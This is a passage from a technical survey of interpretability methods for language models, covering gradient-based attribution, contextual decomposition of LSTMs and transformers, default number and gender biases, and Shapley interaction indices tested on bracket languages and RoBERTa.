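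Context-mixing measures can be defended as a way to study individual layers, for instance to find the layer in which the position of a masked verb takes in the grammatical number of "pictures". The BERT agreement study found that the usual gradients don't show this. Bastings and Filippova accept that studying the role of attention is a legitimate goal, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

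The reply works for value zeroing's layer-by-layer tables, but not for the combined whole-model scores, which Abnar and Zuidema and later Mohebbi and colleagues tested against blank-out. That test concerns which inputs affected the output, so the case for saliency methods still needs an answer for those scores.

### Noise, baselines and memory

In deep networks, gradients can vary erratically between nearby inputs. Achtibat and colleagues found that on film reviews, gradient times input identified important tokens for Llama 2 only slightly better than a random ranking. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, but in their test on Wikipedia text it did worse than a random ranking. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also add settings that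 users cannot tune because they don't know the correct attribution.

The scores from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the method gives $x$ a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, and a score of 0 with a baseline of 1. Both scores are correct, since the output changes between 0 and 2 but not between 1 and 2. Similarly, using "key" as the baseline for "keys" would measure the effect of the plural, while a neutral baseline would measure the effect of the whole word.

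A neutral baseline is hard to find for most chatbots. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that decoders trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, learn to treat a mask that way. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a fully masked prompt as the baseline, so the scores add up to the effect of adding the prompt.

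Memory is the main obstacle on long inputs. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and these take up more space as the text gets longer. A program can store only some of them and recompute the rest, so that memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, but this requires a second forward pass. Blank-out needs no stored results but takes one forward pass per token. A single gradient takes little time. In one example, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 for the forward pass. Integrated gradients multiply that time by the number of points on the path.

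### Newer rules and second-order methods

Some recent papers fix or generalize relevance propagation. *Revisiting LRP* adds rules for positional encodings, the part of a transformer that represents word order, because earlier versions ignored them and so lost relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance propagation rules to the basic operations that software already records for backpropagation, so a new architecture doesn't need its own implementation.

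Fisher Scope, by Liu and colleagues, scores tokens by their effect on the model's whole distribution over next words, which is useful in translation, where several continuations may be equally good. An ordinary gradient can't do this because the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved, the KL divergence, is zero at the actual input and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. Fisher Scope instead uses the second derivative to find the direction in which a small change to the final vector would alter the probabilities most. It then measures how strongly each input token can move the final vector in that direction, which takes only one backward pass. But the method still treats the network as linear, so it would miss the input to a saturated unit such as $\min(x, 1)$.

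HETA uses second derivatives of the network as well. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed it for decoders and score token $i$'s influence on a target word as

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma D_i)$$

$M_i$ comes from attention rollout to the target position, weighted by the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to estimate how sharply the target's log-probability curves as the token's vector changes. $D_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are set to 0.5.

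They justify the Hessian by pointing to flat regions, where gradients vanish. Their example is $\max(0, a + b - 2)$ at $a = b = 0$, where the gradient is zero although a large enough increase in $a$ would change the output. But the second derivative is zero there too. They also fault integrated gradients for assigning nothing on a path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), but the output is 0 at both ends, so there is nothing to attribute. The same problem can occur with smooth functions. On the S-shaped curve from the agreement example, at $s = 6$, the first and second derivatives of the log-probability are both about 0.0025 in size. In such cases only the masking term, which is close to blank-out, can be expected to help.

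Pramanik and colleagues also want to capture interactions between tokens, but their estimate of $S_i$ uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to token $i$. It leaves out the entries for pairs of different tokens, such as those describing how "Many" and "keys" interact.

In the HETA paper's experiments, HETA beat every rival on every test, and removing any of its three components lowered the scores. One test measures the share of attribution on the relevant passage minus the share on an irrelevant one. This difference can't exceed 1 for scores that are never negative and add up to 1, but the paper reports 4.80 for the model GPT-J. The result is hard to interpret because the calculation must have differed from the published definition.

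HETA also takes a lot of computation. For 512 tokens with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the full Hessian would have more than 4 trillion entries. The researchers estimate what they need from random samples and work in windows of 512 tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they compute the second-order terms in only the last six layers. Even so, they report that HETA takes more time and memory than other methods and is less efficient on long texts.

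## Contextual decomposition and default reasoning about number and gender

Attribution methods divide a prediction among the input words, but part of a prediction may not come from any of them. Networks also add learned constants, called bias terms or intercepts, which are the same for every input. If those constants favour "is" over "are", a model can produce the right verb after "The key to the cabinet" without using "key". Generalised contextual decomposition, a method developed in Amsterdam, measures the contribution of the intercepts separately from that of the words.

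### Splitting an LSTM's memory

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed the original method for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network that many language models used before transformers. After reading word $t$, an LSTM holds a memory $c_t$ and an output vector $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

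The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $g_t$ is the new content that could be added to memory. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add, and how much of the memory to output. Each gate depends on the current word's vector $x_t$, the previous output $h_{t-1}$ and an intercept. The forget gate, for example, is $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the agreement example. If the forget gate stays near 1 through "to the cabinet", the plural information from "keys" is still in memory when the model predicts the verb.

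Contextual decomposition starts with a phrase in focus, such as "keys", and splits every state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The inside part, $\beta_t$, comes from the phrase, and the outside part, $\gamma_t$, is everything else. Multiplying the final $\beta_t$ by the output matrix gives the phrase's contribution to each word's logit.

The function $\tanh$ doesn't split into one part per input, so Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time and average over the possible orders. With two inputs, the share of the first is

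$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

This is the Shapley value again, with the inputs to one function as the players. Suppose "keys" contributes 2 and the intercept contributes 1, so the output is $\tanh(3)$, or 0.995. If "keys" is added first, its share is 0.96 and the intercept's is 0.03. If the intercept is added first, its share is 0.76 and that of "keys" is 0.23. The averages are 0.60 for "keys" and 0.40 for the intercept. But Murdoch and colleagues always put the intercept first because they saw better results that way.

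The method also needs a rule for dividing up the products in the memory update. Suppose the memory holds 2, all from "keys", when the LSTM reads "to". The forget gate is 0.9, of which 0.2 comes from "keys", 0.3 from the intercept and 0.4 from "to", so the memory keeps 1.8. The original method credits "keys" with (0.2 + 0.3) × 2 = 1.0 and assigns the other 0.8 to the outside part, because "to" was involved in keeping it. After three such words, "keys" gets credit for only 17% of the remaining memory, although all of it came from "keys".

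Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on sentiment classifiers. Of the five methods they compared, it was the only one that scored "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite". They also looked for film reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's. They then measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

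These tests reward scores that match what a phrase means on its own, so they measure plausibility. The word "favorite" may have made the classifier more negative in that sentence, since "used to be" indicates little about quality until something good follows it. If so, a negative score would be faithful. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object similarly in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that phrases are labeled without regard to the rest of the sentence.

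### Separating out the intercepts

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, make three changes. First, they average over all orders, including those in which the intercept comes later. Second, they let the researcher choose which products count as inside. Third, in their standard setting, a phrase is credited with its content even when other words control the gate, so "keys" in the example above would get the full 1.8. They reason that the subject determines the form of the verb, while the words in between help determine when the model should use that information. The rule follows an earlier version of relevance propagation for LSTMs, which assigns no relevance to gates, so it leaves out what a word contributes by controlling them.

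By choosing which products to include, a researcher can put the intercepts in focus instead of a phrase. The inside part then consists of the network's initial state and the intercepts' contributions, while every word counts as outside. The words still influence the gates, so the result can differ between sentences. The opposite choice puts the subject in focus and leaves out every product that involves an intercept.

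Jumelet and colleagues applied this to a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, which Gulordava and others had trained on Wikipedia. A second LSTM gave similar results, and the code is in their diagNNose library. The test sentences, such as "The boys near the car greet", came from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). For each sentence, they kept only the inside part of the final state, added the output layer's intercept, and checked whether the correct verb form still scored higher than the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which it did.

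| Sentences | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

In the sentences with attractors, the intercepts favour the singular verb almost every time, so they favour the correct verb in 98.8% of cases with a singular subject and 0.0% with a plural one. A plural subject is enough to produce a plural verb in every case. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts a singular verb unless there is explicit evidence for a plural.

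The default is singular even though the plural verbs in these tests were more than five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones. As Lakretz and colleagues point out, the English plural form is also the infinitive and goes with "I" and "you". The intercept in the output layer reflects these frequencies, since it is higher on average for plural verbs, but the singular default is in the intercepts of the gates and the memory update. This default may have developed partly to compensate, because an LSTM whose output layer always favors "greet" has to offset that bias to predict "greets" after a noun phrase.

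### What survives a different ordering

After reviewers had seen the paper, Jumelet and colleagues noticed how much the position of the intercepts mattered. They recalculated all their results and kept the old ones in an appendix. The next table shows the test that leaves out the intercepts. Its last column shows the results without the output layer's intercept as well, which favours plural verbs.

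| Sentences | Intercept always first | All orders | All orders, no output intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 7.7 | 69.7 | 86.3 |
| Simple, plural | 65.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 14.3 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 82.7 | 100 | 100 |

Jumelet and colleagues say that the change did not affect their conclusions qualitatively. This is true of the intercepts' preference for the singular. In sentences with attractors, intercepts alone get at least 98.8% of singular cases and at most 7.0% of plural cases right under either ordering, though their accuracy on simple plural sentences rose from 7.3% to 32.7%. The asymmetry between subjects also remains, with plural subjects doing better than singular ones in every column.

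The claim that singular verbs depend on the intercepts is much weaker than it first appeared. The paper still says that the model without intercepts strongly prefers plural verbs, which fits the old figure of 7.7% but not the new one of 69.7%. The new figure means that the subject alone usually led to the correct singular verb. Without the plural-leaning intercept in the output layer, it did so in 86.3% of cases. Singular nouns therefore contribute evidence for singular verbs, but less reliably than plural nouns do for plural verbs.

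Another of the paper's arguments has a similar problem. When subject and attractor were both singular, keeping only the subject lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 93.0%, and Jumelet and colleagues concluded that the model was using information from outside the subject. But the drop came from the output layer's intercept, a constant added to the subject's contribution. Without the intercept, the subject's contribution favoured the right verb 99.7% of the time.

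### Does keeping one part show causation?

When the subject was plural and the attractor singular, keeping only the subject's part raised accuracy from 92.0% to 100%. Jumelet and colleagues cite such results as evidence of a strong causal relation between plural subjects and plural verbs. But the procedure runs the network once, on the whole sentence with every intercept in place, and then adds up some of the resulting terms, so it never tests the network under changed conditions. The 7.7% and 69.7% figures both describe the same network on the same sentences. Deleting the intercepts and rerunning the network would give a single result, so at most one of these figures could match it.

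*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the original contextual decomposition method only approximates a word's effect, because words interact nonlinearly, and that one source of error is how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

Arras and colleagues tested the original method on tasks where they knew the right attribution. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. For addition, the scores correlated almost perfectly with the numbers. For subtraction, the correlations should have been close to 1 and −1, but they were −0.26 and −0.50. Subtraction requires the network to use its gates to track which number came first, and they suspect that splitting a gate becomes inaccurate when its value is close to 0 or 1. Carrying a subject's number past an attractor also relies on gates,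 so this result is worrying for the agreement study. The generalised version might do better, because it treats gates much like a relevance propagation rule that passed both tests, but the experiment didn't include it.

The original method did much better at finding important words in a sentiment task. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words per sentence, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much more accuracy fell than when they removed random words. This extra drop was 92% as large as the one from removing the words that blank-out picked.

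Lakretz and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence from the same Wikipedia LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and reran the network. Two units had a large effect. Disabling one reduced accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors from 87.2% to 54.2%. Disabling the other reduced accuracy on plural subjects with singular attractors from 92.0% to 48.0%. Disabling either unit made little difference in simple sentences.

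The network evidently stores the information that a subject is singular and relies on it when a plural attractor favors the wrong verb. If the singular were only a default, disabling the singular unit should have done little harm. The default may matter more when nothing competes with it. On a test set of sentences from real text, disabling the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while disabling the singular unit lowered it by less than ten percentage points.

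A singular noun between a plural subject and its verb can also cause errors. The LSTM was right in 92.0% of sentences like "The boys near the car greet" but in only 68.9% of those like "The boys near Pat greet". A default alone doesn't explain why accuracy is lower with "Pat" than with "the car".

### Predicting "he" or "she"

Jumelet and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM has a default gender. They had it continue 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns, such as "The father likes the woman, because". In a second set, they replaced the nouns with occupations that are only stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows how often the full model preferred "he" to "she".

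| Subject and object | Unambiguous nouns | Stereotyped occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100% | 100% |
| Male, female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| Female, female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

Nouns with an unambiguous gender strongly affect which pronoun the model prefers, and when the two nouns differ in gender, the model slightly favours the subject's. When both nouns are stereotypically female occupations, the model still prefers "he" in 84.6% of cases.

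Part of the reason is the output layer's intercept, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". All else equal, that difference of 1.66 would make "he" about five times as likely as "she". The training text contained nearly four times as many instances of "he" as "she", so here, unlike with verbs, the default is the more common form. The other intercepts also favour "he". In the sentences with unambiguous nouns, they led to "he" in at least 92% of cases on their own.

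Female nouns still contribute strongly to "she". In sentences with a female subject and a male object, keeping only the subject's part gave "he" in 29.2% of cases, and in 0.6% after the output intercept was removed. The order of the intercepts also affects the results. With two female nouns, the subject's part alone gave "he" in 50.0% of cases under the old ordering and 77.2% under the new one, but the preference in the intercepts was 100% under both.

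Jumelet and colleagues also conclude that the model correctly links pronouns to the people they refer to, because male nouns contribute more to "he" and female nouns more to "she". This evidence seems too weak, because a model that merely associated "father" with "he" and "woman" with "she" would show the same pattern without linking the pronoun to either person.

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, found a similar asymmetry without using decomposition. They trained three LSTMs of nearly the same design and tested whether a simple classifier could tell male from female words using only the vectors the network looks up for them. A single unit gave about 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the whole vector. That unit mainly distinguished female words from all others, while information about male words was spread across the remaining units. One would expect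 this if the model treats "female" as a special mark and "male" as the default. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that, because of this asymmetry, a correction that treats the two genders symmetrically may introduce new biases.

### Contextual decomposition in transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to transformers, under the name CD-T, and uses it to find circuits, the subsets of a model's components that account for its behaviour on a task. CD-T focuses on an attention head instead of a phrase. The outside part is the head's mean output over a set of comparison texts, and the inside part is the head's current output minus that mean.

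To carry the split through a later attention layer, CD-T first calculates attention weights from the inside parts of the queries and keys alone:

$$\alpha^{\beta} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q^{\beta} \cdot k^{\beta}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \alpha^{\gamma} = \alpha - \alpha^{\beta}$$

The inside part of the output is $\alpha^{\beta}$ times the inside part of the values, and the rest goes outside. The two parts add up exactly to the output, but this rule amounts to putting the inside part first instead of averaging over orders. It also returns to the 2018 treatment of products. Suppose a head gives "keys" a weight of 0.88 and "The" 0.12, and the component in focus contributes 1 to the value at "keys" but nothing to the query or key vectors. The softmax of two zeros gives each word a weight of 0.5, so CD-T credits the component with 0.5, although the head passes on 0.88 of its contribution.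 Since ordering changed the LSTM results so much, its effect would be worth testing here too.

The search for a circuit works backwards from the output:

1. For every earlier head $s$, carry the split forward to the current targets. The first target is the model's score on the task.
2. Rank the heads by their effect on the targets. For a target $t$ inside the network, this is the size of the inside part relative to the outside part, $\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1 / \lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1$.
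3. Add the top heads to the circuit, remove any that don't help, and make the new heads the next targets.
4. Stop when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

Each decomposition takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand: choosing the right name in a sentence about two people, completing a date range with a later year, and filling in a variable name in Python documentation. They used GPT-2 small for the first two tasks and a four-layer model without feed-forward networks for the third. They measured agreement with the manual circuits by ROC AUC, which is 1 if a method ranks every head in the manual circuit above every other head and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. CD-T averaged 0.97 and took seconds, whereas ACDC, an established method that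 tests connections by replacing activations, often took hours and did no better on any task.

Agreement with a manual circuit doesn't prove that the model uses the circuit's heads, so Hsu and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the LSTM study lacked. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit and reran the model. CD-T needed fewer heads than a gradient-based method to match the full model's average score, though manual circuits did better than both at the same size. CD-T's circuits were also more faithful than at least 80% of randomly chosen circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's heads.

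A circuit can do well on average but fail on individual inputs. On the Python task, the CD-T circuit kept most of the full model's average margin in favour of the correct variable name (3.24 against 3.66). But it chose the right name in only 57% of cases, while the full model did so in every case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for comparing circuits, reports overlap with known components, recovered behaviour and performance after ablation separately, because a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others.

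CD-T takes its mean activations from altered texts that earlier researchers designed for each task, such as the same sentences with random names, although Hsu and colleagues say the method requires no examples made by hand. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts the method to work without such texts to study languages with little data. CD-T's ranking inside the network also ignores whether a head helps or hurts the prediction, and the experiments covered only attention heads in small models.

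### Is singular the default in transformers too?

The CD-T experiments did not look for default number or gender, but other studies have found a similar asymmetry in how transformers handle number. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) measured models' surprisal at verbs after subjects like "the slogan on the posters". After a singular subject, a plural attractor such as "posters" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb, "were", by 2.4 bits. A singular attractor after a plural subject had a much smaller effect. We would expect this if plural nouns carry a signal that singular nouns mostly lack, although behaviour alone can't show how the model represents number.

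Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, examined the representations directly using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as short lists of features, ideally with one meaning each. These features are designed not to take negative values, so a model that encoded singular as the opposite of plural should need a separate feature for each. In the word vectors of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, nearly all the features that affected verb number marked plurals, and the only one that marked singulars was in Llama. Pythia also had a feature in its output layer that selected singular verbs by default, and plural nouns affected the verb mainly by suppressing this feature.

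Solinsky and Pakhomov then changed these features and reran the models. In plural sentences like "The men in the park", setting Pythia's strongest plural feature to its value in the singular version closed 63% of the gap in verb preference between the two versions. The reverse change in the singular version closed only 26%. For Gemma's main number feature, the figures were 47% and 25%.

In Llama they were 33% and 67%, so adding the plural mark had more effect than removing it. Singular features also appeared in Pythia when the sentences were longer. Interventions in all three models therefore support the finding that they mark plurals more than singulars, but the relative effect of adding and removing the mark varies between them.

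## Interactions between words and grammatical structure

Most of the methods described so far score each word separately, so they can't show that two words matter only in combination. Suppose a network reads two symbols and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the baseline symbol matches nothing. Then neither symbol has any effect without the other. The table compares this network with one that adds half a point for each symbol and one that needs only one of the two, like a model that can get the plural from either word in "Many keys".

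| | Match | Sum | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the first only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with the second only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each symbol | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise interaction | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The three networks work differently, but their Shapley values are identical. What separates them is the pairwise interaction:

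$$f(\text{both}) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\text{neither})$$

This is how much more $a$ adds when $b$ is present than when $b$ is absent. It is positive if their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, zero if the effects add up, and negative if the two are redundant. For "keys" and "cabinet" in the earlier example, it is 0.85 − 0.95 − 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.20, the amount that the Shapley value split equally between them.

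### Averaging over the other words

In a longer sentence, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. Let $T$ be a set of those other words. The interaction in that context is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index both average this quantity over all contexts, with different weights. For a sentence of $n$ words they are

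$$\mathrm{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(T), \qquad \mathrm{STII}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single player that joins the others in random order. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed the Shapley-Taylor index so that the scores for single words and pairs would add up to the model's total change in output. Suppose three words each add 1 to the output, and a bonus of 6 is added when all three are present, for a total of 9. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 1 to each word and 2 to each of the three pairs, which adds up to 9. The Shapley interaction index gives 3 to each pair, so the pair scores add up to 9 even though the bonus is only 6.

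The two indices can also differ on whether there is an interaction. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least two of three plural cues are present, and 0 otherwise. Without the third cue, the first two have an effect only together ($\delta = 1$). With it, they are redundant ($\delta = -1$). The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally and gives 0, while the Shapley-Taylor index puts two thirds of the weight on the case without the third cue and gives 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zero a defect, because the network depends entirely on combinations. But zero is a correct average of 1 and −1, and neither score shows that the relation reverses when the third cue appears, so a score for each pair can hide the influence of a third word.

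Three simpler or faster measures also appear in the experiments below:

- Group ablation removes both words from the full input and records the drop, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i, j)$.
- Archipelago first sorts words into interacting sets. It then scores a set $I$ by adding it to the baseline input $x'$, as $f(I \text{ only}) - f(x')$.
- Integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients to their own output, $\mathrm{IG}_i(\mathrm{IG}_j(f))$, to measure how much one word contributes to another word's contribution.

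Group ablation and Archipelago don't subtract the words' separate effects. Both would give the "Sum" network in the table a score of 1, although its symbols don't interact. Integrated Hessians avoid this problem in principle, but they can give odd results. *Faith-Shap* (2022) shows a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". Both Shapley-based indices rank "blown" and "away" as the strongest pair, whereas integrated Hessians rank two punctuation marks first.

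### How to remove a word

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) distinguish between the method for removing a word and the method for scoring the effect. The two choices are independent, so any of the scores above that compare outputs can be used with any removal method.

Methods that remove "keys" from the sentence "Many keys are missing" differ in how they replace it. A static baseline always uses the same replacement, such as a vector of zeros or a padding token. Interventional sampling draws replacements independently of the remaining words, so it may produce "Many of are missing". Observational sampling draws replacements that fit the remaining words, such as "letters". A fourth option is to calculate the scores against many complete baseline inputs and average them.

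Observational sampling keeps the input natural, but it tends to put back the information about number that the researcher meant to remove, because nearly every noun that fits between "Many" and "are" is plural. Jumelet and Zuidema cite an argument by Janzing and others that conditioning on the remaining words is wrong, since removing a word should break its link with the rest of the sentence. However, replacing a word without this conditioning can produce inputs such as "Many of are missing", on which a model may behave erratically.

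### Brackets with known partners

To find out which combinations are faithful, Jumelet and Zuidema needed networks whose dependencies they knew, so they trained small networks to tell well-formed strings of an artificial language from corrupted ones until the networks classified all the training and test data correctly. In the simplest language, a string is well formed if its first two symbols match, as in the opening example. In another, Dyck-2, strings consist of round and square brackets that must nest properly, so "([])" is well formed and "([)]" isn't. Each bracket has one partner, and a faithful method should show a strong interaction between the two.

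They scored each method by average relative rank. For every bracket, the method ranks the others by how strongly they interact with it. The partner's rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, is averaged over all brackets. Random rankings score about 0.5. The results below are for an LSTM with 20 hidden units, and transformers gave similar ones. In the "swapped" column, the baseline for each bracket is the same bracket of the other type, such as "[" for "(".

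| Method | Zero vector | Swapped | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – |

The baseline matters far more here than which of the two Shapley indices is used. The Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance when the baseline is a zero vector, and perfect when the baseline is swapped brackets.

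Swapping works because it gives partner brackets a larger interaction than brackets that aren't partners. If we swap one bracket of a pair, the string is no longer well formed, but swapping its partner too makes it well formed again. In an otherwise intact string, the interaction between partners is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping two brackets that aren't partners breaks two pairs, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

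Under the published formula for group ablation, swapping both partners leaves the output unchanged and gives a score of 0, so partners should rank last. The reported 1.000 makes sense only if the researchers ranked these scores in the opposite order.

Swapping requires knowing the structure of the language in advance, so it offers little guidance for English. It isn't always the best choice for artificial languages either. On palindromes, where each symbol in the first half has a partner in the second, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.933 with a similar substitution and 1.000 with either kind of sampling. The zero vector again did poorly, scoring 0.472.

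### Does perfect accuracy reveal the rule?

The experiment assumes that the networks learned the intended rules. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network must rely on the grammar to be right every time, and Jumelet repeats the argument in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024).

For Dyck-2 this doesn't follow. The researchers corrupted each string by changing one bracket into a different one. A well-formed string has equal numbers of "(" and ")" and equal numbers of "[" and "]", and changing one bracket always upsets at least one of these balances. A network that counted the four kinds of bracket would therefore also reach 100%, without checking whether they nest. It would accept "([)]", but none of the corrupted strings are like that, because producing one takes more than one change.

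The results suggest that the LSTM did more than count. A counting network ignores order, so in "()()" the first bracket would interact equally with both closing brackets, and an accurate method could not pick out its partner every time. With swapped brackets, the Shapley interaction index picked out the partner every time. An inaccurate method is unlikely to have recovered the intended rule from a network that didn't use it.

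The figure of 0.989 for observational sampling provides no such support. This procedure gives the network only strings like those in its data, which a perfectly accurate network classifies correctly whether it counts or tracks partners. Both kinds of network would therefore produce nearly the same outputs and interaction scores, so the scores in this setting describe the data more than the network. Testing the LSTM on strings like "([)]" would have been a more direct check.

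Perfect accuracy also doesn't determine how a network responds to a zero vector, which was never an input during training. This may be why the zero baseline did so badly.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested the methods on a RoBERTa model trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows exactly which interactions this model uses, so they compared the methods' scores with dependency parses, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys are missing", for instance, "The" depends on "keys". For each word, they measured how highly each method ranked this link among all the word's interactions.

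| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – |

On English, the zero vector does better than interventional sampling for all three methods that used both, whereas on brackets it did much worse. For the Shapley interaction index, the zero vector scored 0.746 and interventional sampling 0.696 on English, compared with 0.555 and 0.923 on brackets. By this measure, someone who relied on the bracket results would have chosen the wrong baseline for RoBERTa.

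Evidence that a method is faithful on a small, controlled task may not carry over to a large language model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the Attribution Generalisation problem. They suggest that either the bracket results don't predict which methods are faithful for RoBERTa, or they do predict this, and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than one might expect.

On the second reading, a faithful method should score low, and the zero vector's 0.746 would be misleading. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a vector of zeros is a better neutral value in RoBERTa than in the small networks. But their evidence is its better agreement with the parses, which supports it only if RoBERTa follows the parses. To decide between the readings, we would need independent evidence of which word pairs RoBERTa relies on. Sentences in which group ablation agreed better with the parse were only slightly more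 likely to get a high acceptability score from the model (a correlation of 0.14), which gives weak support to the second reading.

It is also unclear how good a score of 0.746 is. Random rankings score about 0.5, but words often depend on a neighbour, so a method that ranked nearby words first would score above 0.5 without detecting any grammar. Some real interactions also don't follow dependency links. In a sentiment classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, the opening word "A" strengthened the effect of "crisp" in "A crisp psychological drama", apparently because the classifier gives more weight to praise at the start of a review.

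### Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) later took distance into account in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. They calculated approximate Shapley-Taylor scores for word pairs in Wikipedia text, and compared only pairs that were equally far apart and equally far from the word the model had to predict. In GPT-2, words with fewer dependency links between them interacted more strongly, but in BERT the direction of the effect varied.

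The paper calls the relation in GPT-2 strong, but the correlations are only between −0.05 and −0.09, so the relation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite, with interactions following syntax closely in BERT but not in GPT-2. That version cut texts at 50 tokens instead of 20 and approximated the scores differently. Because the finding reversed under these changes, it is weak evidence about either model.

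The results on idioms are more convincing. In the 2025 study, both models showed stronger interactions between words in the same fixed expression than between other words at the same distance. The effect was larger for expressions like "close call", where the words lose their usual meanings, than for ones like "near miss", where they keep them. Both kinds consist of words that often occur together, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. But the score is the length of a vector of interactions, which is never negative, so it can't show whether the words of an idiom depend on each other or are redundant.

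### Scaling to long texts

Exact interaction scores are as costly as exact Shapley values, so Jumelet and Zuidema kept to sentences of at most 14 tokens.

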